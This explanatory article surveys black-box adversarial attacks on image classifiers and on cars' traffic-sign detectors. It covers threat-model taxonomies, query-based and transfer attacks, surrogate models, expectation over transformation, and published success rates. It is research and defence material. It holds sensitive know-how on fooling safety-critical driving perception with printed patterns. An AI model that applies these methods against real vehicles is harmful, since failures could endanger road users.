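# Black-Box Threat Models: Attacks on Deployed AI Systems, and on Cars of Different Makes, by Adversaries Who Do Not Know the Model

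## What it means to attack a model one does not know

In a black-box attack on an AI model, the attacker tries to make the model err without knowing its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or its weights (the numbers set during training). The attacker has only what the product shows to any user. Most AI products are black boxes to the public because manufacturers sell the use of the model without disclosing the model itself.

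A stop sign with a few printed patches stuck on it still looks like a stop sign to a human driver. Cars of several makes may pass it, many of them with a camera behind the windshield and software that looks for signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence of such equipment at 13 or more of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. Carmakers do not disclose the models that these systems run, and the person who placed the patches has seen none of them. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the roof of a parking structure. They computed patterns on publicly available models, printed them, and drove four recent production cars past the altered signs.

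### Adversarial examples

The patched sign is an adversarial example: an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while people still get it right. The usual definition concerns a classifier, a model *f* that assigns one label to a whole image. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, write *x* for the image, *c(x)* for its true label and δ for the change, or perturbation. The attacker looks for a δ such that

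f(x + δ) ≠ c(x), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The left half requires the model to err, and the right half limits the size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖ₚ, to a budget ε. The choice of *p* determines how size is measured. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the two images, each treated as a list of pixel values. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 3 percent of the range.

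An attack of this kind is untargeted, since any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label ŷ beforehand and needs f(x + δ) = ŷ. If the model classifies a stop sign as a yield sign, an untargeted attack has succeeded, but a targeted attack meant to produce an 80 km/h sign has failed. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the targeted goal is never easier.

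The formula fits a road sign only roughly. It lets the attacker set each pixel, which in a car would mean control of the camera, as Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) point out in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. An attacker with stickers can change only the scene in front of the camera. So Eykholt and colleagues allowed visible perturbations, confined them to parts of the sign's surface, made them resemble graffiti, and looked for a pattern that works on average over many distances and angles. The budget then limits the change's location and appearance more than its strength. According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), an earlier paper by Eykholt's group was the first to test sign classifiers in this way, with black-and-white stickers.

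### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

How much a successful attack proves depends on what one assumes about the attacker. Security researchers state these assumptions in a threat model, which covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) counts knowledge as one of the capabilities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the two separately in its official taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

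For models that classify or predict, NIST recognises three attacker goals: making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong outputs (an integrity violation), and extracting private information from it. The person with the patches wants wrong outputs and gets them by evasion, NIST's term for changing the input to a finished model without altering its training. Of the six attacker capabilities that NIST lists, this person certainly has control over some of the data that the deployed model receives, and may also have query access. In a query, the attacker gives the target one input and observes the output. Anyone who can borrow or rent the right car can make a few queries.

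Vassilev and colleagues define three kinds of attack by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings that governed training). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

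This white-box definition is stricter than evasion requires. A white-box attacker's strength comes from the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction and rate at which a small change would increase the model's error. Anyone with the architecture and weights can compute it without the training data, so it makes sense to call that attacker white-box too. NIST studies such attackers because they are the worst case, and a defense that holds against them should hold against weaker ones.

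A black-box attacker has no access to the target model's gradient and must find a substitute for it. Sources disagree about which substitutes the definition covers. The NIST chapter on black-box evasion describes an attacker who queries the target. *The Outline of Deception* describes attacks on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker fully controls. Suya and colleagues include both, as well as attackers who can make no queries at all. For cars, the broad definition is the practical one. It counts attackers as black-box if they do not know the model's architecture or weights, whether or not they can query it, although the kind of access greatly affects what they can achieve.

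Even a black-box attacker must know at least roughly what the model takes as input and what it outputs. This is easy to know for a car's sign-recognition model, which takes camera images and detects signs whose appearance is public.

### How black-box attacks began

Deceiving a learned model is older than deep learning; Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004. For deep neural networks the starting point is Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term "adversarial examples". They asked for the smallest perturbation *r* that makes a classifier assign a chosen label *l*:

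minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where the last condition only ensures that the result is still a valid image of *m* pixel values. They solved this approximately, with full access to the network, and succeeded for every image they tried.

Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained two networks on one half and a third on the other. Adversarial examples computed against a network from one half misled networks from the other half 5.1 to 8.2 percent of the time, while random noise of about the same strength caused errors 2.2 to 2.6 percent of the time. When they raised the average distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the adversarial examples succeeded 22 to 50 percent of the time, while the error rate from noise stayed under 3 percent. This effect, in which an input made to mislead one model also misleads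 another, is called transfer. The networks were small, the task was easy, and the least visible perturbations barely transferred. Still, the gap between adversarial examples and random noise is hard to explain away, and it meant that an attacker could prepare an attack on one model and use it against a different one.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, built a method on this. Their attacker sees only the label that the target assigns, which researchers call hard-label feedback, and trains a substitute from the answers:

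1. Collect a small set of typical images. For digits, 150 images from a public test set were enough, and so were 100 that the researchers wrote by hand on a laptop trackpad.
2. Send them to the target and record the labels.
3. Train a substitute network *F* on the labelled images.
4. For each image, add a copy shifted by a small step λ in the direction to which the substitute's output is sensitive: x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]). Here Õ(x) is the target's label, J_F holds the derivatives of the substitute's outputs with respect to the pixels, and sgn keeps only plus or minus.
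5. Have the target label the new images, and train again.

Step 4 is what keeps the number of queries down. It places the new images where the output is changing, so that the substitute learns the target's boundaries between classes; when the researchers tried random noise images instead, the substitute learned nothing useful. Once it is ready, the attacker treats the substitute as a white box. The main technique was the fast gradient sign method,

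δ = ε · sgn(∇ₓ cost(F, x, y)),

which moves every pixel up or down by ε, whichever increases the substitute's error on the correct label *y*. The attacker then submits the result to the real target.

The targets were models hosted by MetaMind (a company that offered deep learning online), Amazon and Google, and one traffic sign classifier on the researchers' own machine. With ε = 0.3, the targets misclassified these shares of the adversarial examples:

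| Target | Task | Attacker's starting images | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Digits | 150 from the test set | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | Digits | 100 drawn by hand | 78.72% |
| Amazon | Digits | 100 from the test set | 96.19% |
| Google | Digits | 100 from the test set | 88.94% |
| Local model | 43 types of traffic sign | 500 or 1,000 from the test set | 64.24–69.03% |

The Amazon and Google figures took 800 queries each. The substitutes were mediocre copies. The better of the two used against MetaMind read 81 percent of digits correctly, compared with the target's 95 percent, and the least accurate of the traffic sign substitutes transferred about as well as the others or better. Not knowing the architecture made the attack less effective. In a separate test on their own digit model, Papernot and colleagues got a transfer rate of 76 percent with a substitute that copied the target's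 design, and 43 to 66 percent with eight other designs. At stronger perturbations the other designs reached 72 to 80 percent, so the researchers call the effect limited. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended the attack to substitutes and targets that use different machine learning techniques.

These rates became the standard evidence that an attacker's ignorance of a model does little to protect it, but they need qualifying. The researchers had created the hosted models by uploading digit images and letting each service train a classifier automatically. The test was blind, because they could not see what the service had built, but nobody was relying on these models. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) makes the same distinction between the Google service in this experiment, which customers train on their own data,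 and Google's ready-made image recognition product. Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, a simple type known to be vulnerable to such attacks. The NIST taxonomy describes the queries as score-based, meaning that the attacker sees the model's confidence, but Papernot and colleagues discarded the probabilities that Amazon returned and used only the label. For cars, the larger limitation is that every image went to the classifier as a cropped and centered file, so the experiment did not test attacks under road conditions.

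### From a sign to a driving system

A car's camera delivers a stream of images of a whole street, and a detector has to find the objects in each image as well as classify them. YOLO v2, the detector that Eykholt and colleagues attacked, divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For each box, it predicts a confidence that the box contains an object and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software then discards boxes that score below a threshold. A tracker links detections from one image to the next, so that the car keeps track of objects the detector briefly misses. A planner uses the tracked objects to decide whether to cruise, stop or change lanes, and a controller turns that decision into braking, throttle and steering.

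In a driver assistance system, where a human remains responsible, the chain may be shorter and end in a symbol on the dashboard. Cars with more automation add parts to the chain. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on autonomous driving, includes localization, which works out where the car is, and prediction, which estimates what other road users will do next. It also mentions end-to-end designs, in which one network replaces most of the chain, but describes them as demonstrations only, a judgment about the industry in 2022.

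A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, such as a stop sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there. The names come from *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018); Eykholt and colleagues had earlier called much the same things Disappearance and Creation Attacks. Against a detector like YOLO v2, hiding a stop sign means pushing its score below the threshold in every box where it might be detected, while an appearing attack needs only one box above the threshold. A car can cross a junction without stopping if the stop sign is hidden, and it can brake unnecessarily or stay stuck in the road if it detects a phantom sign or obstacle.

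Motion makes both harder because, as the car approaches, the sign grows, shifts across the image, and changes in angle and lighting, while the patches on it stay the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that an attack must fool the detector in most images, including those from a useful distance, since a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 meters to brake on a dry road. Even if the detector fails often, the car's behavior may not change. In simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues (*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, 2023), the strongest of five attacks hid the stop sign from the detector about 71 percent of the time, but the car still stopped in every run.

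The person with the patches therefore has two problems. The first is to mislead a model that nobody outside the manufacturer has seen, which requires something to make up for the missing gradient. This could be a surrogate model, answers from the target, or a physical trick that would disturb almost any camera. The second is to make one altered sign work on every make of car that drives past. Patches that mislead one car may do nothing to the next, and results so far point in both directions. In the rooftop tests, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car failed, while *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports 97 percent success for false signs shown to cars of two brands.

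## The kinds of access a black-box attacker may have

The rooftop patterns and the false signs were both black-box attacks, but that term means only that the attacker does not know the model. Black-box attackers can differ in what they observe, the data they hold and the models they can practice on, and any of these differences can determine whether an attack works.

Suya and colleagues sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by these resources, using four dimensions: whether the attacker can query the target, how much the target reveals in reply, how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has.

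### Queries and feedback

An attacker without interactive access must choose an input without having seen the target respond. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who cannot run the victim's detection software. An attacker with interactive access can send an input, look at the result and adjust the next one. Rate limits, fees and the fear of attracting attention usually cap the number of queries. An exception is a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave (a protected area that keeps the weights encrypted). The attacker can query this model continuously without seeing its weights.

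A black-box attacker may get one of three levels of feedback. The least informative is the hard label, which is the predicted class alone. With top-k feedback, the attacker also sees confidence scores for the k most likely of N classes, where 1 ≤ k < N. With complete feedback, the attacker sees a score for every class. Even k = 1 is more informative than a hard label, because the attacker can see the confidence drop before the label changes.

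The experiments in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* give an idea of how much each grade of access helps an attacker. The researchers attacked InceptionV3, a public classifier with 1,000 classes. Each attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label and changed no pixel value by more than 5 percent of the brightness range.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries per image |
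|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | about 2.7 million |

The last row is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000. One commercial service at the time charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries, so a typical label-only attack on a single image would have cost about $6,500 at that price. Newer algorithms need fewer queries, but the order of the rows will probably stay the same.

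### Data and ready-made models

Suya and colleagues measure the quality of the attacker's data by how much its images, labels or both overlap with the target's training data. The overlap is complete if the attacker has the target's training data or can draw from the same source. It is partial if, for example, the target's developers added some public datasets to a private collection. The researchers consider no overlap the closest case to commercial services, whose operators keep their training data private.

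Quantity has only two levels, enough to train a useful model and not enough. The researchers don't fix the boundary, because it depends on the task, but they suggest that one could set it where a surrogate's accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the target's.

A sub-axis records whether the attacker can get pretrained models, which other people have trained and released. Someone who downloads such a model benefits from its training data without seeing it. Suya and colleagues therefore count this attacker as having no data, but rate data quality by what the model was trained on. They note that good free models are plentiful for images but may be lacking in security-critical fields. For road signs, Wang and colleagues could compute all their patterns on public models.

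### The combinations nobody had studied

Three levels of overlap, two amounts of data and four kinds of access (no queries, or queries with one of the three grades of feedback) make 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no attack for half of them in the literature up to 2023.

| Attacker's data | No queries | Hard label | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, too little | Studied | Studied | One attack | Studied |
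| No overlap, ample | None | None | None | None |
| Partial overlap, too little | Studied | None | None | One attack |
| Partial overlap, ample | None | None | None | None |
| Complete overlap, too little | Studied | Studied | None | Studied |
| Complete overlap, ample | Studied | Studied | None | Studied |

Eight of the twelve gaps concern an attacker who has plenty of data, but whose data resembles the target's training data only loosely or not at all, even though Suya and colleagues think this is perhaps the most relevant case in practice. An attacker can easily collect many roughly similar images from the internet and open datasets, but can rarely sample from a company's private training data. Their example is an attack on a medical image classifier by someone who has ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Someone attacking a car is in much the same position, because they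 can download any number of photographs of road signs but have none of the carmaker's own recordings.

Researchers have most often studied an attacker who cannot query the target but has a pretrained surrogate model whose training data matches the target's. This assumption probably overstates what a real attacker can do. Suya and colleagues cite evidence that attacks can be much less successful when the training data does not overlap, so transfer rates measured in a laboratory where surrogate and target share a dataset are a poor guide to how well an attack will work on a car.

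The top-k column is also nearly empty, although commercial services typically return a few scores. Suya and colleagues tested whether existing methods carry over to this setting, using targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries and feedback consisting of the top label and its confidence. They adapted the Square Attack, a strong random-search method for complete feedback. The adapted version clearly beat the only earlier top-k attack as the number of queries grew. But SignFlip, a hard-label attack that ignores the confidence score, did better than both over most of the query range.

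An attacker can always ignore extra information, so the best possible top-k attack must be at least as good as the best hard-label attack. The experiment shows how much room the top-k attacks had to improve. With 10,000 queries, the best hard-label attack succeeded 20 percent of the time and attacks with all scores succeeded almost always, while Suya and colleagues reported a little over 30 percent for their own top-k adaptation. A failed attack in a setting that few people have worked on is therefore weak evidence that the setting is safe.

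### What the attacker knows about the model

None of the four dimensions records whether the attacker knows the target's architecture or how its developers trained it. A notation from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, covers this part. They write the attacker's knowledge as a tuple,

κ = (D, X, f, w),

where D is the training data, X the set of input features, f the learning algorithm together with the objective that it minimizes, and w the parameters that result from training. A white-box attacker has all four. A black-box attacker has

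κ̂ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ),

where a hat marks a substitute: the attacker collects other data, picks another learning algorithm and ends up with other weights. Only X has no hat, because the features of an image are its pixels and everybody knows that. Demontis and colleagues give this attacker no queries and regard that as the most realistic assumption.

A full description needs both the tuple and the scheme of Suya and colleagues, because the tuple omits queries and the scheme omits f. Even then, D̂ doesn't specify how closely the attacker's data resembles D. Demontis and colleagues would ideally draw D̂ from the same distribution as D, but the NIST taxonomy lists access to identically distributed data as a typical gray-box assumption, so by that standard their ideal black-box attacker is a gray-box attacker. The same is true of every attacker in the bottom two rows of the table above who really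 has such data.

### One word for different attackers

Surveys give contradictory definitions of "black-box". *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls query attacks gray-box and reserves "black-box" for transfer attacks. It argues that a query extracts information from the victim model, whereas an attacker with a surrogate learns nothing from the victim. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reverses the terms, using "black-box" for attackers who query the target and "grey-box" for transfer attacks. A reader who applies one survey's definition to a success rate from the other will attribute that rate to the wrong attacker.

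Other papers define black-box access differently. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* equates it with query access. In line with this, *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) uses a separate term, "no-box", for an attacker who has neither queries nor a large training set, and describes this attacker as having neither white-box nor black-box access. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) distinguishes three types of black-box attacker. A non-adaptive attacker knows the distribution of the training data, an adaptive one can query the target freely, and a strict one may know nothing about the data but can collect pairs of inputs and outputs.

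*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) defines black-box access most generously, giving the adversary the target's architecture and training procedure. In the experiments, the adversary also trains a local model on the target's training data, though always with a different architecture. The researchers allowed this much knowledge because they were testing a defense, which should hold against an attacker who knows about it. But by the definitions used here such an attacker is gray-box, and a success rate against that defense does not carry over to an outsider who prints an adversarial pattern without knowing the model. *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (2023) acknowledges that no clear line separates white-box, gray-box and black-box attacks.

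Research on driving adds a complication, because the model is only one part of the car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, separate two levels:

- At the model level, a black-box attacker knows only what goes into the model and what comes out.
- At the system level, a black-box attacker knows only the sensor inputs and the outputs, such as steering and braking, and sees none of the components in between.

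Most attacks in this literature are white-box at the model level and black-box at the system level. The taxonomy covers 21 papers that traced an attack through to a vehicle's behavior. Almost all of them needed no inside knowledge of the system, but only four were black-box at the model level. Three of those four changed what the car sees, using dots on the road, painted lines or projected images. The fourth used a tool that injects faults into a driving agent's weights, which is an odd fit for an attacker who does not know the model.

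Newer papers show how much labels such as "black-box" can conceal about an attacker's access. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which two simulated pedestrians wear halves of a pattern that a car mistakes for a stop sign. The researchers call the attack black-box at the model level because they computed the pattern on a surrogate detector, and gray-box at the system level because they copied the camera settings from the benchmark behind the target driving agent. Few papers label their attacks this carefully, and the detail lets readers see that the surrogate worked with images much like the target's own.

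*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) assumes a "restricted black-box setting" in which the attacker cannot query the target at all but may use surrogates or fixed manipulations. This strictly limits what the attacker can know about the model, but the label "black-box" does not specify what access the attacker has to the car. One of the paper's three attacks adds perturbations directly to the digital camera images, which requires far more access than putting up a printed sign.

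*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify. It describes its attack as gray-box but says the setting "closely approximates" a black-box one, since the attacker need only know that the target contains a Transformer, a common type of network. However, its threat model gives the attacker the gradients of the target's Transformer backbone, and computing these normally requires the backbone's weights. Only the experiments that tested finished adversarial examples on other models can support the claim about the black-box setting.

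### Four attackers in the scheme

Four hypothetical attackers show how much the differences matter. Three want to mislead cars, and the fourth wants to mislead an online service that labels pictures.

| Attacker | Queries | Feedback | Data and models | Known parts of κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by with a printer | None | None | Public sign photographs and public detectors | X |
| Owner of the same car | Few on the road, perhaps many on a workbench | A dashboard symbol or the car's reaction | The same, plus recordings of their own | X |
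| User of a cloud vision service | Many, for a fee | Top-k scores | Public images, with unknown overlap | X |
| Supplier's former employee | None without a car | None without a car | Possibly data close to the training set | X, f, perhaps part of D |

The passer-by can learn how public models react to a pattern, but nothing about the target. Watching traffic hardly helps, because when a car slows down at the sign, an attentive driver may be the one braking. The attack must therefore either transfer from public models to the target or use a physical trick that needs no model. This attacker is very ordinary, yet with a large collection of sign photographs also falls into one of the empty cells, the one for partial overlap with ample data and no queries.

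The owner can test a pattern before using it against other cars of the same model. Each drive past a sign is one query to the whole system, and the answer is a hard label at best. If no symbol appears, the detector may have missed the sign, or the software may have suppressed the symbol. The larger obstacle is the number of queries an attack needs. At one drive a minute, without a break, the 11,550 queries in the table of feedback grades would take eight days, and 2.7 million would take more than five years.

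Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, suggest that an attacker could make a large number of queries to a self-driving car by taking it apart, overriding the input signals and measuring the output signals. They did not try it. If this works on a given car, the car's owner goes from the most limited form of query access to something like the enclave case. An owner who reads out the weights is no longer a black-box attacker.

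Of the attackers in the table, the cloud user learns the most from each query, because this attacker sets every pixel of the file and receives several labels with scores. According to its documentation, Google Cloud's vision service returns ten labels by default, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and lets the user request a different number. Ilyas and colleagues found that the length of the list varied from image to image and that the scores were hard to interpret, but they could still use the scores to guide an attack. The attacker learns about the service from these queries, and learns something about a car only if the result transfers.

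The former employee may know the architecture, the training procedure, the camera and the kind of data the supplier collects. This makes the person a gray-box attacker, though *Ensemble Adversarial Training* would still say black-box, or a white-box attacker if they kept a copy of the weights. What they know may go out of date when the supplier retrains the model and the weights change, but the architecture and most of the data may stay the same, so the employee can still build a better surrogate than any outsider. According to the 2024 taxonomy of driving attacks, white-box attacks become realistic if the model leaks or if the attacker's surrogate closely resembles the target. A former employee could bring about either. On the road, however, this attacker has no more power than the passer-by, and both put something printed where a camera will see it.

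### What a black-box claim has to state

Papers often leave such details out. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues frequently had to infer the threat model from the description of the algorithm, and their reviewers at first disagreed more about the attacker's knowledge than about any other category.

Such omissions can reverse a ranking. Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, a query attack that uses four surrogate models. It averaged 1,242 queries and so looked better than the Square Attack, which averaged 2,317 without surrogates. They then gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates, simply by trying a transfer attack first and querying only for the images on which it failed. This reduced the average to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for ODS-RGF.

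Before anyone can compare one black-box result with another, both papers need to state:

1. Whether the unknown box is the model or the whole system, where the attacker's input enters (an image file, the camera signal or the road) and where the attacker observes the output.
2. Which parts of κ the attacker knows. This includes the architecture family and the training procedure, even if the attack makes little use of them.
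3. How many queries the attacker makes and whether they go to the target itself or to a copy. If the researchers try several patterns on the target and report the best one, those trials are queries too.
4. What each query returns: a label, a few scores, all scores, or only the behavior of the vehicle.
5. Where the attacker's data comes from, how much there is, and how far its images and labels overlap with the target's training data.
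6. Which pretrained models the attacker uses, and what data their developers trained them on.
7. Whether the attack is targeted, how large a change it allows, and whether the target has any defense. Many attacks come close to 100 percent on undefended classifiers with a generous budget, but in one test by Suya and colleagues, halving the budget pushed some below 60 percent.
8. How long the attack ran and how the attacker decided to stop. One transfer attack in their tests rose from under 20 percent to nearly 80 percent with more computing time. Success on the surrogate was no guide to the right moment, since it reached 100 percent almost at once.
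9. Whether the competing attacks had the same queries, data and surrogates.

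## Attacking through a substitute model

The passer-by with a printer, who gets no answers from any car, can prepare a pattern on a surrogate. The attack has three steps:

1. Choose a surrogate. The attacker downloads a public model that does the same job as the target, or trains one on similar images.
2. Compute the pattern on the surrogate. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, this is an ordinary white-box attack. A program computes the gradient, changes the pattern slightly in the direction that increases the surrogate's error, trims the change to the permitted limits, and repeats this until the error stops growing.
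3. Show the finished pattern to the target. The target played no part in the calculation, so this is a first try.

An attacker who can query the target model could use its answers to correct the surrogate, as Papernot and colleagues did with their digit classifiers. Without queries, the attacker's only contact with the target is in step 3.

Step 2 has to go further than the original attack by Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for the smallest perturbation that works. Such a perturbation barely crosses the surrogate's boundary between two classes, and the target's boundary will lie somewhere else. Demontis and colleagues use the whole perturbation budget to find the input that the surrogate misclassifies most confidently. Researchers widely agree that such inputs transfer better.

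### Averaging over models and views

For one image file and one surrogate, the attacker would maximize a single error value. A printed pattern has to work on an unknown model and in pictures that no camera has taken yet, so researchers maximize an average:

maximize over δ: (1/N) Σᵢ E_{t∼T} [ Lᵢ(t(x, δ), y) ], with i running from 1 to N.

Here t(x, δ) is the picture a camera would take of scene *x* with pattern δ in it, under one random choice *t* of distance, angle and light. T is the range of such choices, and E is the average over them. Lᵢ is the error of surrogate *i* on the correct answer *y*, and N is the number of surrogates.

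The attacker uses the inner average, known as expectation over transformation, because they can't know the conditions under which the camera will see the pattern. Fine detail that misleads a surrogate from 10 meters may blur away at 30 and so add little to the average, which favors shapes that work over the whole range. The attacker uses the outer average because they don't know the model. Exploiting a quirk of one surrogate raises only one of the N error terms, so this average favors patterns that exploit weaknesses all the surrogates share.

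Averaging an attack over many views does not ensure that it transfers to other models. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, designed a vehicle camouflage that shifts the three-dimensional box a detector draws around the vehicle, so that it seems to move into another car's path. They computed the camouflage on one detector, BEVDet, and tested it in recorded driving scenes. Averaging over random changes of position, angle and size during the calculation increased the box's shift on BEVDet from 0.43 to 0.68 meters in the third camera frame. But it did almost nothing for transfer, as the resulting camouflage moved the box by only 0.01 and 0.05 meters on two other detectors.

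A plain average over viewing angles can also hide an angle at which the attack often fails. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, attacked Dolphins, a driving model that takes camera images and answers in text. Their camouflage often failed at 22.5 degrees, so when computing it they sampled that angle three times as often as 45 or 67.5 degrees. They also cropped and rescaled the images, because the camouflage worked less well at 10 meters than at 5.

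### Why patterns transfer

Demontis and colleagues explain transfer with a short calculation. Let ℓ be the target's loss, which is the error that its training reduced, and let ℓ̂ be the surrogate's loss. For a small perturbation δ, a straight-line approximation gives the target's new loss:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x).

The attacker doesn't know the target's gradient ∇ℓ and uses the surrogate's gradient ∇ℓ̂ in its place. Under the limit ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, the surrogate's loss rises most if the attacker spends the whole budget in the direction of that gradient:

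δ̂ = ε ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖₂.

Putting δ̂ into the first formula gives the loss gained on the target:

Δℓ ≈ ε (∇ℓ̂ᵀ∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖₂ = ε ‖∇ℓ‖₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would follow the target's own gradient, for which cos θ = 1, and would gain ε‖∇ℓ‖₂. To first order, then, a transfer attack gains exactly the white-box gain times the cosine, and it can never gain more than the white-box attack.

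Suppose the cosine between the surrogate's direction and the target's gradient is 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees, and a white-box attack would raise the target's loss by 2. The transfer attack raises it by 0.6. An attacker would need about 3.3 times the budget to raise it by 2, provided the approximation still holds at that size. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colors has 150,528 values, and a random direction among that many values typically has a cosine of about 0.003 with the gradient, so the surrogate's cosine is about a hundred times as large. The pattern has no effect if the cosine is zero, and it raises the target's confidence in the right answer if the cosine is negative.

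The fast gradient sign method, which limits the change to each pixel separately (p = ∞), uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. The gain then depends on how often those signs match the signs of the target's gradient, and a match counts most at the pixels to which the target is most sensitive.

For cars, the calculation is a rough guide at best. The straight-line approximation holds for small perturbations or gently curved loss functions, but a sticker is a large perturbation because it replaces the pixels it covers. A higher loss also doesn't change the output until it passes some threshold, so 30 percent of the white-box gain may cause no errors or may be more than enough to cause them. The attacker also can't compute the cosine, because that requires the target's gradient. Demontis and colleagues had both models in their experiments, and found that the cosine correlated with how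 close the transfer attack came to matching the white-box attack.

### Vulnerable targets and simple surrogates

The factor ‖∇ℓ‖₂ in the formula depends only on the target, not on the attacker's surrogate. A model with large gradients reacts strongly to small changes in its input. Demontis and colleagues found that models with strong regularization, a penalty during training that keeps a model simple, had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. Gradient size is a useful comparison only between models of the same type, so a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily easier to attack.

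The surrogate's complexity also matters because a complex model's loss has many narrow peaks whose positions depend on the particular training images. An attack on that model climbs the nearest peak, and the target may have no peak there. Demontis and colleagues propose measuring this by the variance of the loss across surrogates that differ only in their training sample.

They tested the idea on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained a simple and a complex version of each of six types of classifier, using 5,900 images for each target and another 5,900 for each surrogate. On average the simple versions were better surrogates, even with only a fifth of the surrogate data, though their adversarial examples needed larger and more visible changes. An attacker with no queries and a small sample of the right kind of data could therefore attack most of these classifiers.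 The test was generous to the attacker, however, because the target and surrogate images came from the same collection of digits.

The way a deep network is trained can affect transfer more than its size does. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, applied adversarial training to 36 architectures. This defense trains a model on correctly labeled adversarial examples to make it robust. For the transfer test, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and a robust version. They used every surrogate to compute altered versions of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. The table gives the share of altered photographs that the targets still classified correctly, so a low number means strong transfer.

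| Surrogates | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Robust surrogates worked better against both kinds of target. To find out why, the researchers mapped which pixels influenced the models most. For a photograph of an ostrich, a robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while its standard counterpart relied on feather texture and patches of background. Many models use an ostrich's shape, so a perturbation that disrupts the shape affects many of them. Carmakers who adopt this defense and publish the resulting model would give attackers better surrogates.

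The figure of 13 percent makes the defense look weaker than it is. The robust models were trained against changes of up to 2 brightness levels, an eighth of what the test allowed. Even on unaltered photographs, they classified only 50 to 72 percent correctly across the 36 architectures. These limitations don't affect the comparison between surrogates, since both kinds were used against the same targets.

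### Several model families at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can use several surrogates to reduce the risk of relying on one that matches it poorly, but the surrogates have to differ from one another. Suppose the gradients of N surrogates each have a cosine of 0.3 with the target's gradient, and are equally long and at right angles to each other. Their average has a cosine of 0.3 × √N with the target's gradient, which is 0.6 for four surrogates. If the four gradients were identical, the cosine would stay at 0.3, so the three extra surrogates would not help.

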